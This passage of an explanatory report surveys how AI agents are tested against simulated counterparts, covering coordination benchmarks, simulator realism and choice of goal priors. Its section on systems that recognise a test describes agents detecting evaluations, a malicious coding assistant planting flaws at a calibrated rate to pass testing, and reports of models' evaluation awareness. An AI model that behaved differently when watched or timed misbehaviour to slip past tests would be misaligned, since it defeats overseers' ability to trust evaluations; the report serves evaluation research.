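and the software then averages over the partners. Dividing by the best response's score allows for differences in the partners' abilities. Earning 60 points is perfect with a partner who makes 60 possible, while 100 points is only half of what the system could have earned with a partner who makes 200 possible. Wang and colleagues found that existing methods did worse on this measure with expert partners than with moderately skilled ones. An average of raw scores could have hidden this, because experts make higher scores possible.

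The kitchen also limits how many responses a test can require. In two commonly used kitchens, the methods scored about the same, and even agents that had trained only with copies of themselves did well. The differences grew when the researchers added recipes or made the cooks pass ingredients in both directions. Similarly, if simulated sellers can only name a price, giving them more varied goals will add few new responses. The evaluator would do better to first let them negotiate over delivery terms and other clauses.

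### Agreement with human players

Wang and colleagues checked their tool against 145 people, who each played one-minute rounds with seven agents in two kitchens. They compared the human ranking of five of the agents with the rankings from three kinds of simulated partner. The table shows the rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones.

| Simulated partners | Coordination Ring kitchen | Counter Circuit kitchen |
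|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval's selection | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Imitations of human players | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Agents trained by self-play | 0.70 | 0.10 |

Five ranks contain little information. On Coordination Ring, the difference between 0.90 and 0.70 comes from a few agents moving by one or two places. Of the 120 possible orders of five agents, five have a correlation of at least 0.90 with the human order. All the rankings also put the agent trained by plain self-play last. If that result was predictable, only 24 orders remain, and four of them reach 0.90, so a random guess among them would do as well one time in six. The perfect match on Counter Circuit is stronger evidence, since a random guess would achieve it one time in 24, but it comes from a single kitchen.

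Training and testing also overlapped for one of the five agents, which came from a method called HSP and trained with partners built in much the same way as ZSC-Eval's. On Coordination Ring, people ranked this agent third and ZSC-Eval ranked it second. The higher rank may be a coincidence, since tests with imitations of human players also put it second, but familiar partners could have given it an advantage.

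A test can rank agents correctly and still miss important failures. Two purchasing agents could keep the same order in every test while both fail with a kind of seller that no test included. This matters to a company with one purchasing agent because it wants to know which sellers will cause trouble.

Researchers also use the term *cross-play* for pairing agents from separate training runs. According to *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025), the agents may share hidden expectations about their partners if all the runs use the same method, so the paper adds 40 partners from four other kinds of training. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) combines cross-play within and between methods with imitations of people and real people. Researchers don't yet know whether rankings from cross-play hold for human partners. *Cognitively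 Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) describes a planned study with people to test this.

### Goals that leave out saboteurs

Every partner's goal in ZSC-Eval includes the game's shared reward. Wang and colleagues included it to prevent sabotage, and they limited the partners' other preferences to rule out unusual behaviour. They also discarded partners that could not deliver a soup even when paired with their best response. The test therefore cannot show how a system copes with someone who wants it to fail.

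The equivalent in purchasing would be to give every seller a positive α and a few quirks, such as a dislike of long contracts. With the stipulated numbers, the agent never fails with cooperative sellers. The test could therefore show complete coverage of the responses these sellers require and no failures, even though the agent would fail in 40% of its deals with strongly spiteful sellers.

Excluding saboteurs is reasonable for a benchmark about cooperation. Rahman, Fosong and colleagues likewise consider only partners with whom some policy can score above a threshold set by an expert, because people seldom meet a teammate nobody can work with. Rahman, Cui and Stone argue against excluding partners who sabotage anyone who does not follow their convention, since real teammates may do this. But in their own experiments, they prevented such sabotage by hiding information about the partner.

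Minimum coverage sets also apply to games in which the players' interests conflict, but Best Response Proximity has to be modified. Suppose a seller insists on a clause that would cost the company more than the whole deal is worth. The best response is to decline, which earns zero, so the formula would divide by zero. The evaluator could instead subtract what the agent earns from what the best response earns, a difference researchers call *regret*. An agent that signs and loses $10 has a regret of $10, and an agent that declines has a regret of zero.

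### An average that hides failures

To average the ratios, Wang and colleagues use the *interquartile mean*, which discards the lowest quarter and the highest quarter of the scores. Suppose a system earns these ratios with eight partners:

0, 0, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9

The interquartile mean is 0.8, although the system failed completely with two of the eight. The plain mean is 0.625. In a test with 20 sellers, an agent that earned nothing with the five worst could get the same interquartile mean as an agent that did almost as well with those five as with the rest.

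Discarding extreme scores makes sense when they result from chance, such as an unlucky training run, but in a safety test the lowest scores may be the most important results. Selecting partners for diversity makes these scores more likely to be discarded, because it can leave only one or two partners of each unusual kind, and failures with so few partners can easily fall into the lowest quarter. Wang and colleagues also recommend reporting the range of the middle half of the scores, which leaves out the same failures.

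*JaxAHT* (September 2026) also divides by the best response's score, but it reports a plain average over every partner, with a confidence interval. This is an improvement, though a mean of 0.625 could also come from a system that earns 0.625 with everyone. Reporting each partner's result separately would distinguish the two cases. *CooT* (2025), which selects partners with ZSC-Eval's method, also publishes the best response's score for each partner, so readers can see how much was possible.

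### The cost and accuracy of best responses

Training best responses takes a lot of computation. JaxAHT trains each one for 10 million steps with a single partner, so 30 partners would take 300 million steps, and filling in the complete cross-play matrix would require testing 900 pairs. Faster software makes this practical for small games. JaxAHT ran 300 copies of one training method on a single graphics processor in 126 minutes, compared with an estimated 202 hours for an older implementation. Negotiation in free text usually needs a call to a language model for each reply, so training a best response to every seller would take much more computation.

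The results are also approximate. JaxAHT estimated the highest possible score with each partner as the best score that any of its trained responses achieved. Agents trained with many partners sometimes beat these estimates, perhaps because skills learned with one partner helped with another. JaxAHT then raised the estimates to the best scores observed, but the true maximums could be higher still.

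Underestimating the best possible score makes the system look better than it is. If the best possible score is 200 but the evaluator's best response earns 160, a system that also earns 160 will appear perfect when it has achieved only 80% of the maximum.

Training errors can also make two nearly identical partners appear to need different responses if one training run went better than the other. The cross-play matrix can reveal this, because each response will then do about equally well with both partners. In JaxAHT's matrices, most partners did best with their own response, but some responses worked well with several partners, especially partners produced by the same method.

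JaxAHT added a second check for the opposite problem, in which partners behave almost identically but seem to need different responses because the best response to each is so fragile. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise which pair of players had produced a recording of a game. In the kitchen they examined, recordings of different pairs formed mostly separate groups, which suggests that the partners did behave differently.

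An evaluator testing a purchasing agent could have several strong agents negotiate with each simulated seller and use the highest result as the reference, instead of training a best response to each seller. JaxAHT suggests something similar for games, using agents that already have general skills. The reference would still be only a lower bound on the best possible result, and if all the agents overlooked the same harmful clause, the evaluator would too.

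### Measuring the distance between policies

Comparing what counterparts do takes much less work than finding the best response to each of them. In *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) compared partners' behavior in a test of agents meant to adapt by reading the history of their games, without further training. The agents learned from games with 80 partners trained by reinforcement learning, then met four families of hand-written partners. None of the partners was hostile or deceptive, and none changed its strategy.

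To check that the new partners were different, the researchers calculated the *Hamming distance* between policies, which is the share of sampled situations in which two policies choose different actions. The distance between trained and hand-written partners was typically above 0.5. Their behaviour therefore differed, but they did not necessarily require different responses. In the colour game, a partner who always picks red and one who always picks blue are at the maximum distance of 1, but the best response to both is the same.

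A small distance can be just as misleading. Two sellers might make identical offers throughout a negotiation, but one then adds a harmful clause to the final contract. They would differ in only a small share of situations, yet an agent that signs without reading would fail only with the seller that added the clause. Jing and colleagues sampled situations from games in which the first player acted at random, and such a player may rarely reach the situations where the difference matters.

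The results show why an evaluator also needs to know what the best response would earn. Across the familiar kitchens, the two main learning methods averaged 8.1 and 7.4 points, and an agent that acted at random averaged 7.4. Scores depended heavily on the partner. One family of partners could do most of the work alone. In four of the six kitchens, both learning methods scored 40 with this family, and the random agent scored between 35 and 40. Such partners hardly test cooperation, however unusual their behaviour.

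At the other extreme, one family of partners contributed very little on its own, and both learning methods scored zero with it in the same four kitchens. Without a best response for comparison, a reader cannot tell whether the agents missed a chance to cooperate or these partners made success impossible.

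## Measuring coverage against records of real counterparts

A company that has records of real sellers can compare its simulated sellers with those records. The records may contain kinds of behaviour that nobody thought to declare, and they show roughly how common each kind is. ZSC-Eval's comparison with human players checked only whether the test ranked agents in the right order. Comparing simulated counterparts directly with real ones can also show which kinds of behaviour the simulation lacks.

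### Sorting conversations into clusters

Two conversations are almost never identical, so the evaluator first has to group similar ones. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) group people's conversations with AI assistants in four steps.

1. A language model describes the user's behaviour in each real and simulated conversation, such as how they make requests, react to answers and give background information.
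2. An embedding model turns each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings end up close together.
3. Clustering software sorts all the conversations, real and simulated, into groups of close neighbours.
4. The researchers calculate what share of the real conversations and what share of the simulated ones fall into each cluster.

When the researchers skipped the first step and embedded the conversations directly, every simulator looked close to real users. Two conversations about the same piece of code share much of their vocabulary, however differently the users behave. The researchers also checked the clusters by showing 15 people sets of three descriptions, two from one cluster and one from another. The participants picked out the odd one 86.7% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing.

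Suppose the purchasing company's negotiations fall into three clusters. In 60% of the real ones the seller haggles over the price, in 30% the seller stalls, and in 10% the seller tries to add a costly clause. In the simulation, the shares are 85%, 15% and 0%.

| Measure | How to compute it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster coverage | Of the clusters that contain real sellers, find the share that also contain a simulated one | 67% |
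| Recall | Find the share of real conversations that are in clusters with a simulated seller | 90% |
| Precision | Find the share of simulated conversations that are in clusters with a real seller | 100% |
| Forward KL divergence | Σ real × ln(real / simulated) | infinite |
| Backward KL divergence | Σ simulated × ln(simulated / real) | 0.19 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | Average the two distributions, find the KL divergence of each from that average, and take the mean | 0.06 |

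The simulation covers two of the three clusters but 90% of real behaviour. Neither figure depends on how often simulated sellers show each behaviour. If one simulated seller in a thousand tried to add a clause, both figures would rise to 100%, although real sellers try this a hundred times as often.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Forward KL is high when simulated sellers seldom do something that real sellers often do (poor recall), and backward KL is high when they often do something that real sellers seldom do (poor precision).

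Forward KL is infinite here because the third cluster contributes 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0). Researchers avoid this by *smoothing*, which means adding a constant to every frequency and rescaling the results to sum to one. Forward KL then depends heavily on the constant. It is 0.46 after adding 0.001, 0.25 after adding 0.01, and 0.03 after adding 1/3. Mehri and colleagues use a constant of 1 divided by the number of clusters, which would be 1/3 here, and their results are consistent with adding it to each frequency. Forward KL can therefore rank simulators within one study, but its values are not comparable across studies that smooth differently.

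Forward KL also gives rare behaviour very little weight. If a simulation matched the company's records except that it produced strongly spiteful sellers a tenth as often, the forward KL would be only about 0.0014, even if those sellers had their own cluster.

### Real goals but unrealistic users

Mehri and colleagues tested 24 simulators, most of them general-purpose language models instructed to act as a user. The researchers sampled 5,000 conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing from WildChat, a collection of a million real exchanges between people and AI assistants. A language model had extracted a goal from each one, and every simulator pursued these same goals in conversation with the same assistant. The researchers sorted the results into 500 clusters.

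For comparison, they also matched each conversation with one in which a different real user had a similar goal. The table shows the forward KL for this second group of real users and for some of the simulators.

| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.025 | 0.016 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.260 | 0.482 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.261 | 0.482 |
| UserLM-8b, trained to imitate users | 0.328 | 0.392 |
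| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.584 | 0.630 |

Two random samples of 5,000 from a single population would differ by up to about 0.025 by chance, so the two groups of real users were practically indistinguishable. The best simulators on coding were about ten times as far from real users as the two groups were from each other. UserLM-8b did best on writing, but its developers trained it on WildChat, so its training data may have included some of the test conversations.

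The simulators had the goals of real users, in the proportions in which they occurred, so the gap came from how they pursued those goals, and a better goal prior could not have closed it. Simulators were fairly close to real users in what they asked for and what background they gave, but differed more in tone and in the function of each message, such as accepting or rejecting a suggestion. On coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro seldom reproduced terse, businesslike, commanding users. It often produced effusively grateful users who began and ended with pleasantries, a type rare among real users.

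Using several simulators helps a little. Choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each coding conversation reduced the forward KL to 0.236. But many simulators behave alike, and combining two similar ones didn't help. An evaluator who uses five language models as sellers may therefore be testing against far fewer than five kinds of seller.

The descriptions also limit what this comparison can detect, because they mostly concern how a user communicates. A simulated seller could match real sellers in politeness, detail and pace without ever hiding a clause in the delivery terms. To use the method for the purchasing agent, an evaluator would have to add descriptions of what each seller tried to put into the contract.

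### The effect on test results

Unrealistic manners matter if they affect how well the system under test does. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, using τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests from customers of an airline or a shop. They replaced the usual simulated customers with 451 people, who followed the same instructions on 165 tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

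The simulated customers made the agent's work easier. A real customer might start by asking for help with a return, while a simulated one would immediately give a name, an email address and an order number. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, and 1.0% were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. Real customers also complained more angrily, while simulated ones tended to change their approach politely.

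Zhou and colleagues combined such comparisons for 31 simulators into an index from 0 to 100. It averages four scores for behaviour, one for how often the agent succeeds and one for how customers rate it. For each kind of behaviour, the score is

2 × (the smaller rate) / (sum of both rates) × 100

For politeness, GPT-4o would score 2 × 15.3 / 64.3 × 100, or about 48. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the overall index, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 against one another. The behaviour scores compare averages, so unlike cluster frequencies, they cannot distinguish a population of moderately talkative customers from one in which half are curt and half are very talkative.

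The experiment also raises doubts about the automatic score. Of the conversations that τ-bench marked as failures, people judged 70.6% successful. The score could therefore be wrong even if the simulated customers behaved exactly like real ones.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that the gap between simulated and real customers varies with the task and the customer. They used GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's shop tasks. Changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. To compare simulated customers with people, they selected 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. They defined the levels by how often the agent had succeeded with simulated customers in five attempts: 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%.

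These levels average 50%, and the agent's success rate with participants in the United States was 45.2%. The average gap within a level was 15.1 points, but the overall averages differ by only about five points because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. At the 60% level, the agent succeeded with only 39.0% of people, and at the 0% level, it succeeded with 30.8%. Part of the gap at the 0% level may be chance, since a task with a true success rate of 30% would still fail five times in a row about one time in six.

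Among the American participants, the agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gap between simulated and real results was also wider for the second group, at 20.3 points compared with 11.7. A simulation that matched the average customer would hide these differences. The company could have a similar problem if its records came mainly from large domestic suppliers and its agent then negotiated with small foreign ones.

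### Making simulated users more realistic

One remedy is to tell the simulator how real people behave. Zhou and colleagues tried this on 50 tasks by giving GPT-5-mini a persona based on their findings. Some of its behaviour became more realistic, but its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Although this was a small first attempt, it shows that correcting one trait can distort others.

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes a more systematic method called Persona Policies. Like Persona Generators, it repeatedly rewrites a program that produces simulated people. It judges the results by their resemblance to real conversations, though, rather than by how evenly they fill a declared space. The software summarises each conversation in 19 numbers, such as words per message and how often the user objects. It then adds two averages:

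- the distance from each real conversation to the nearest simulated one, which is large if the simulation misses some real behaviour
- the distance from each simulated conversation to the nearest real one, which is large if the simulation invents behaviour

A smaller total gives a higher coverage score. A second score comes from a classifier that estimates how likely each conversation is to involve a real person.

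Averaged over the 19 features, the overlap between the simulated and real distributions rose from 56% to 79%. People who read the transcripts thought 80.4% of the new simulated customers were human, compared with 46.5% for the original simulator and almost the same as for real customers. But on a combined set of airline and shop tasks, the score for reactions to errors barely rose, from 54.4 to 54.8, while people scored 92.2. This would matter to a purchasing company because a seller may react to a mistake by exploiting it.

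The researchers also trained two agents, one partly on conversations with the new simulated customers and the other only on conversations with the original ones. Across 239 conversations with 36 people, the first agent succeeded 36.4% of the time and the second 29.5%. If each agent had about half the conversations, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in four, so the result is encouraging but weak evidence that the more realistic customers prepared the agent better.

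*Mine, Sample, Render* (Triaridis, Sharp and Jojic, 2026) uses statistics from the records to choose the simulator's behaviour. A language model compares small groups of real conversations, lists attributes on which they differ, and labels the conversations with these attributes. Software then draws combinations of attributes according to how they occur together. The simulator has to act out each combination, which prevents it from defaulting to the same polite, patient user every time.

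The researchers took the attributes from 600 coding conversations and evaluated the method on 5,000 others, using Mehri and colleagues' measures. When GPT-5.5 played the users, forward KL fell from 0.526 to 0.310 and cluster coverage rose from 63% to 78%. For GPT-4o, coverage rose from 30% to 73%. Ready-made personas suited to coding generally didn't help. For GPT-5.5, they raised forward KL to 0.540 and cut coverage to 58%.

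About a fifth of the clusters of real behaviour still contained no simulated user. The absolute figures also depend on the set-up. GPT-5.5 with the new method scored 0.310, worse than the 0.261 the older GPT-5.4 scored without any help in Mehri and colleagues' study. The two studies used different assistants, among other things, and a user's behaviour depends partly on what the assistant does. Evaluators should therefore compare simulators only within one set-up.

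Both methods need a collection of real conversations from the area being simulated. The 600 coding conversations would be of little use for simulating sellers, and a company that had just entered a new market would have no conversations to learn from.

### Counterparts who are not in the records

Simulated counterparts that matched the records perfectly would still reproduce the records' omissions. The people in WildChat wanted help with code or prose, and the participants in the τ-bench studies played customers who wanted a refund or a flight. They could be impatient or unclear, but they had little reason to want the assistant to fail. A spiteful seller has such a reason, as does a self-interested one who profits from the agent's mistakes.

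Records of AI counterparts are even scarcer. Those from Project Deal, for example, contain only Claude models. A purchasing agent may meet software that makes a thousand offers an hour, can negotiate indefinitely, and copies any tactic that has worked once. An evaluator couldn't use records of human sellers to estimate how often such software will appear.

### Counterparts who change after release

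Records also become outdated. *Mine, Sample, Render* includes a small demonstration with weather reports. The researchers recorded weather conditions for ten cities in 2016, drew combinations of conditions from these records, and had a language model write a report for each. Even when they used the true frequencies for 2016, the reports covered only 83% of the combinations that occurred in 2017. The language model's writing may have caused some of the shortfall, but the weather also differed between the two years.

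Unlike the weather, which does not respond to forecasts, real counterparts can adapt to the AI they deal with. A seller who loses money to a purchasing agent will look for its weaknesses. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) point to a well-documented case in computer security. Antivirus companies set up decoy computers to attract viruses and study them. Virus writers responded with viruses that try to recognise decoys and attack only real targets, and the companies responded with more convincing decoys. A collection of viruses from before companies used decoys would not have included any that tried to recognise them.

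Sellers can adapt without any change in their goals. Suppose self-interested sellers discover that the purchasing agent overlooks a certain kind of delivery clause, and its failure rate with them rises from 1% to 5%. The overall rate, which was just under 1%, becomes

0.25 × 0 + 0.70 × 0.05 + 0.049 × 0.05 + 0.001 × 0.40 = 0.038

The agent now fails nearly four times as often, although every seller's α is unchanged. A goal prior that was exactly right before release would still be right, but the simulated sellers would be using last year's tactics.

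Some counterparts also delay the harmful behaviour on purpose. Kovařík and colleagues mention HP printers that accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing but rejected them after a software update. HP programmed the change to take effect several months after the update, which made it harder to detect. A seller could similarly deliver a series of small orders on perfect terms and save the costly clause for a large contract. A tester who had only the early records would class that seller as cooperative.

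An evaluator can detect some of these changes by clustering recent real negotiations together with the simulated ones and looking for clusters that contain only real ones. This finds a new tactic only after a seller has used it on the company. To anticipate tactics, the evaluator would have to let simulated sellers practise against the agent, as described earlier.

### Systems that recognise a test

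The system under test may also behave differently if it can tell that a counterpart is simulated. Mehri and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate real from simulated users from their behaviour descriptions. It was right 91% to 99.6% of the time, depending on the simulator. The classifier learned from thousands of labelled examples, which a purchasing agent would not have, but if the difference is that obvious, a capable agent might still notice it.

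This need not involve a conscious plan. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode during them. An AI system could learn a similar habit in training if careful behaviour mattered most in situations that looked like tests.

#### The simulation game

Game theorists have studied the worst case, in which the system has its own goal and will do whatever serves it. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) gives a small example in which an AI agent is to manage a user's money. The agent gains 1 if it invests the money and 3 if it steals the money. The user first runs the agent once in a simulation and hands over the money only if the agent doesn't steal there. Otherwise the agent gets nothing.

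The agent cannot tell the simulation from reality, and it doesn't remember whether it has already been through the simulation. Game theorists call such forgetting *imperfect recall*. Because both situations look the same, the agent has to steal with the same probability p in each. Its expected gain is

(1 − p) × [(1 − p) × 1 + p × 3]

The first factor is the probability of passing the test. The gain is highest at p = 1/4, where it equals 9/8. The agent therefore fails the test a quarter of the time and actually steals the money in 3/4 × 1/4, or about 19%, of cases, whereas it would always steal without the test.

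A second simulation would change the first factor to (1 − p)². The best choice of p would then be zero, so the agent would never steal. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* that such tests screen out some badly motivated agents and make the rest behave well most of the time.

The discipline is weaker if the agent gains nothing from behaving well. Kovařík and colleagues consider a coding assistant whose only goal is to plant security flaws. Its developers run 1,000 tests, release it only if it passes them all, and then use it 10,000 times. The assistant does best by planting a flaw about once in a thousand tasks. It then has a 37% chance of passing every test, after which it will plant about ten flaws. A developer who assumed that a malicious assistant would misbehave at a fixed rate of 1% would put its chance of passing below one in 20,000.

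If the assistant can always recognise a test, it will behave perfectly during testing and plant flaws in every real task. Testing then provides no evidence about its intentions, no matter how varied the simulated counterparts are.

Recognizing real tasks only occasionally can be nearly as bad. Suppose 5% of real tasks contain something that no test contains, such as a confirmation from a real bank. An assistant that plants flaws only when it sees such a sign will pass any number of these tests, then plant about 500 flaws in 10,000 real tasks. Removing the sign from real tasks or adding a convincing copy of it to the tests would help.

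Whether tests can ever be convincing enough is an open question. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) acknowledges the objection that a sufficiently capable agent could always perform some experiment that reveals the simulation, but argues that tests can be indistinguishable from reality under certain conditions. A text negotiation should be easier to imitate than a laboratory, because the purchasing agent sees only messages and documents. But an agent that can look up a seller's website or tax number can easily check whether the seller exists.

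#### Evidence from current models

Developers now regularly report that their models recognise tests. They call this *evaluation awareness* and measure it partly by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 shows significant rates of evaluation awareness and does not always put it into words. It also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 puts it into words significantly more often than earlier models did.

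OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra mentioned being under evaluation much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the AI news site Transformer. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator that tested Astra before its release, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

A low rate of stated awareness of being tested doesn't by itself show that a model is unaware. The trade site Forkast reports that Apollo found such statements in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% from a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo cautioned that Sol might be less aware of being tested or might just show its awareness less.

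Repetitive tests seem to make a model more likely to detect that it is being tested. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation for withholding the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5. The tests were many variants of three extreme scenarios, including blackmail and attempted murder. The model often wrote that it was being tested, and Anthropic suspected that it had detected this in other cases too. An evaluator who generates a thousand sellers from three templates runs the same risk, even if the sellers' goals are evenly spread.

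Tests built from real work should give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 includes forecasts of misbehaviour based on ChatGPT conversations and the company's internal traffic. For Astra, the company ran a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from internal use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI warns in the card that observing no failures does not establish that Astra is reliable in every setting, and that readers should take its evaluation awareness into account.

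These results come from tests of the models' alignment, and an agent negotiating the price of office chairs may have less reason to suspect a test. The company could check its agent's reasoning for signs that it suspects one, and compare the failure rates of negotiations with and without those signs. If the agent fails less often when it mentions a test, the company should expect more failures in real use than in simulation. Even if the two rates are the same, the agent may have recognised the other negotiations as tests without saying so.

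## How the goal prior decides which failures are found

The goal prior sets how often each kind of simulated seller appears. The evaluator would have to choose this prior even if every simulated seller behaved exactly like a real one. Two evaluators who test the same purchasing agent with different priors can find different failures, and the overall failure rates they measure can differ by a factor of more than ten.

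### Meeting a rare kind of counterpart

Suppose the prior gives some kind of counterpart a probability of p. One draw misses that kind with probability 1 − p, so n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of meeting it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^n

In the company's records, 0.1% of sellers are strongly spiteful (α below −0.6). If the evaluator draws 300 sellers from this inferred prior, the chance of getting at least one strongly spiteful seller is 1 − 0.999^300, or 26%. A 95% chance requires 2,995 draws. If the evaluator instead draws α uniformly from −1 to 1, each draw has a 20% chance of producing a strongly spiteful seller, so 14 draws are enough for a 95% chance of getting at least one.

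The agent fails in 40% of deals with such a seller, so under the inferred prior the chance that any one deal produces this failure is 0.001 × 0.40 = 0.0004. At that rate, it takes 7,488 deals to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, compared with 36 under the even prior.

The formula uses the number of sellers rather than the number of negotiations. An evaluator who negotiates three times with each of 100 sellers has run 300 tests but drawn only 100 goals, so the chance of meeting at least one strongly spiteful seller is about 10%.

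By the same arithmetic, a test of a real system can miss its failures. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) studied a simulated humanoid that had learned to stay standing. It fell about once in 110,000 attempts, so having a 95% chance of seeing even one fall required over 300,000 random tests, more than the humanoid had needed for its training. When the researchers compared 50 versions of the humanoid by random testing, 36 never fell during the tests, so the results gave no basis for ranking those 36.

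### One agent with two failure rates

The table compares the inferred prior with a uniform prior over the four kinds of seller. The agent is the same in both cases.

| Kind of seller | Deals in which the agent fails | Share of sellers, inferred prior | Share of failures | Share of sellers, equal weights | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0% | 25% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Self-interested | 1% | 70% | 71% | 25% | 2% |
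| Mildly spiteful | 5% | 4.9% | 25% | 25% | 11% |
| Strongly spiteful | 40% | 0.1% | 4% | 25% | 87% |

The overall failure rate is 0.99% under the inferred prior and 11.5% when all goals are weighted equally. A developer who saw only the first result would work on the small mistakes the agent makes with ordinary sellers, while one who saw only the second would work almost entirely on failures with spiteful sellers.

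The 11.5% is a forecast only for a market in which a quarter of sellers are strongly spiteful. It also depends on how the evaluator divides the sellers into kinds. If the evaluator groups all spiteful sellers into one kind, in the proportions found in the records, the agent fails in 5.7% of deals with that kind. Weighting the resulting three kinds equally then gives an overall failure rate of 2.2%, even though the agent and the sellers are the same.

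### Weighting the results

An evaluator who has tested with one prior can still estimate the failure rate under another by giving each result an *importance weight*:

weight = probability under the prior of interest / probability under the prior used in the test

Suppose the evaluator runs 1,000 deals with each of the four kinds. The agent fails in 0, 10, 50 and 400 of them. To recover the rate under the inferred prior, the weights are 0.25 / 0.25 = 1 for cooperative sellers, 0.70 / 0.25 = 2.8 for self-interested ones, 0.196 for mildly spiteful ones and 0.004 for strongly spiteful ones. The estimate is

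(0 × 1 + 10 × 2.8 + 50 × 0.196 + 400 × 0.004) / 4,000 = 0.00985

This is the same 0.99% as before. The evaluator has also used 1,000 deals to measure the failure rate with strongly spiteful sellers, whereas 4,000 draws from the inferred prior would have included only about four such sellers.

The forecast is less precise, however, because most of it now depends on ten failures with self-interested sellers. To estimate the overall rate as precisely as under the inferred prior, the evaluator needs about twice as many deals.

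Uesato and colleagues prove that the forecast is most precise when the test prior draws each case in proportion to its real probability times the square root of its failure rate. In the purchasing example, this prior would make 86% of the simulated sellers self-interested, 13% mildly spiteful and 0.8% strongly spiteful, with no cooperative sellers. Strongly spiteful sellers would be eight times as common as in the records, but an evaluator would still need almost 400 draws for a 95% chance of meeting one. An evaluator who wants to learn about rare kinds of counterpart therefore has to include more of them than the best forecast requires.

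Weights can't correct an error in the prior of interest. If strongly spiteful sellers turn out to be 2% of those the agent meets, and the other kinds keep their relative proportions, the true failure rate is 1.7%. The evaluator will still calculate 0.99%, and more tests will only make that wrong figure more precise. The correct weight for strongly spiteful sellers is 0.02 / 0.25 = 0.08, twenty times the weight used.

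Giving a kind of seller a probability of zero causes worse errors. If the inferred prior rules out strong spite, the 400 observed failures get a weight of zero, and the evaluator reports a failure rate of 0.95%. If the test never includes strongly spiteful sellers, there are no results from them to weight. According to Uesato and colleagues, a test can leave out a case without causing this second error only if the case never occurs in reality or never leads to failure.

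Weighting also assumes that the simulated sellers of each kind behave like real ones. If simulated self-interested sellers are too polite and the agent rarely fails with them, a weight of 2.8 magnifies the mistake.

### Six ways to choose counterparts

Drawing sellers in realistic proportions and spreading them evenly are only two of the options. Each option relies on a different assumption.

| Method | Which counterparts the evaluator uses | What the method assumes |
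|---|---|---|
| Density matching | Each kind in the proportion in which it occurs | The records give the right proportions, and these will last |
| Even sampling | An even spread over a declared range | The range includes the counterparts that matter |
| Hand-picked edge cases | Unusual counterparts that people have thought of | People can foresee the dangerous cases and agree on the right response |
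| Failure search | Counterparts that are likely to make the system fail | The search can recognise a promising case before testing it |
| Bounded deviation | The worst behaviour close to a learned goal | Real goals lie within the bound |
| Minimax and robust priors | The least favourable mix in a chosen set | The set contains the real mix |

#### Hand-picked edge cases

Knott and colleagues borrowed the idea of *unit tests* from software engineering, where a programmer pairs an unusual input with the correct output. For the cooking game Overcooked, they listed unusual situations and partners, then turned each into a short test with an obvious right answer. For example, if the partner stops moving, the agent should take over the partner's tasks. If the partner is carrying soup and the agent is in the way, the agent should step aside. They wrote several variants of each test because small changes,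 such as where a plate lies, can alter what a trained agent does. They also got ideas for more tests by watching agents play and by playing with them as partners.

None of the agents they trained scored above 65%. The unit tests also led to a different conclusion than the average score with 20 simulated partners. Starting every training game from a position that had occurred in human play made agents better at the unit tests, but their average score with the simulated partners stayed the same or fell.

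In another comparison, training with a mixture of two kinds of partner raised the average score but hardly changed the unit-test results. Knott and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the 20 simulated partners used to calculate the average were a mixture of the same two kinds, so the agents scored higher because they had practised with similar partners.

A company could write similar tests for its purchasing agent. For example, if a seller adds a clause to the final contract that nobody discussed, the agent should object. The evaluator can write this test without knowing how many sellers do this, but without that number the tests can't provide an overall failure rate. Knott and colleagues also acknowledge that even a perfect score would not show that an agent is robust. They left out situations in which the right behaviour was unclear, which were rare in Overcooked but are common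 in negotiations.

#### Searching for failures

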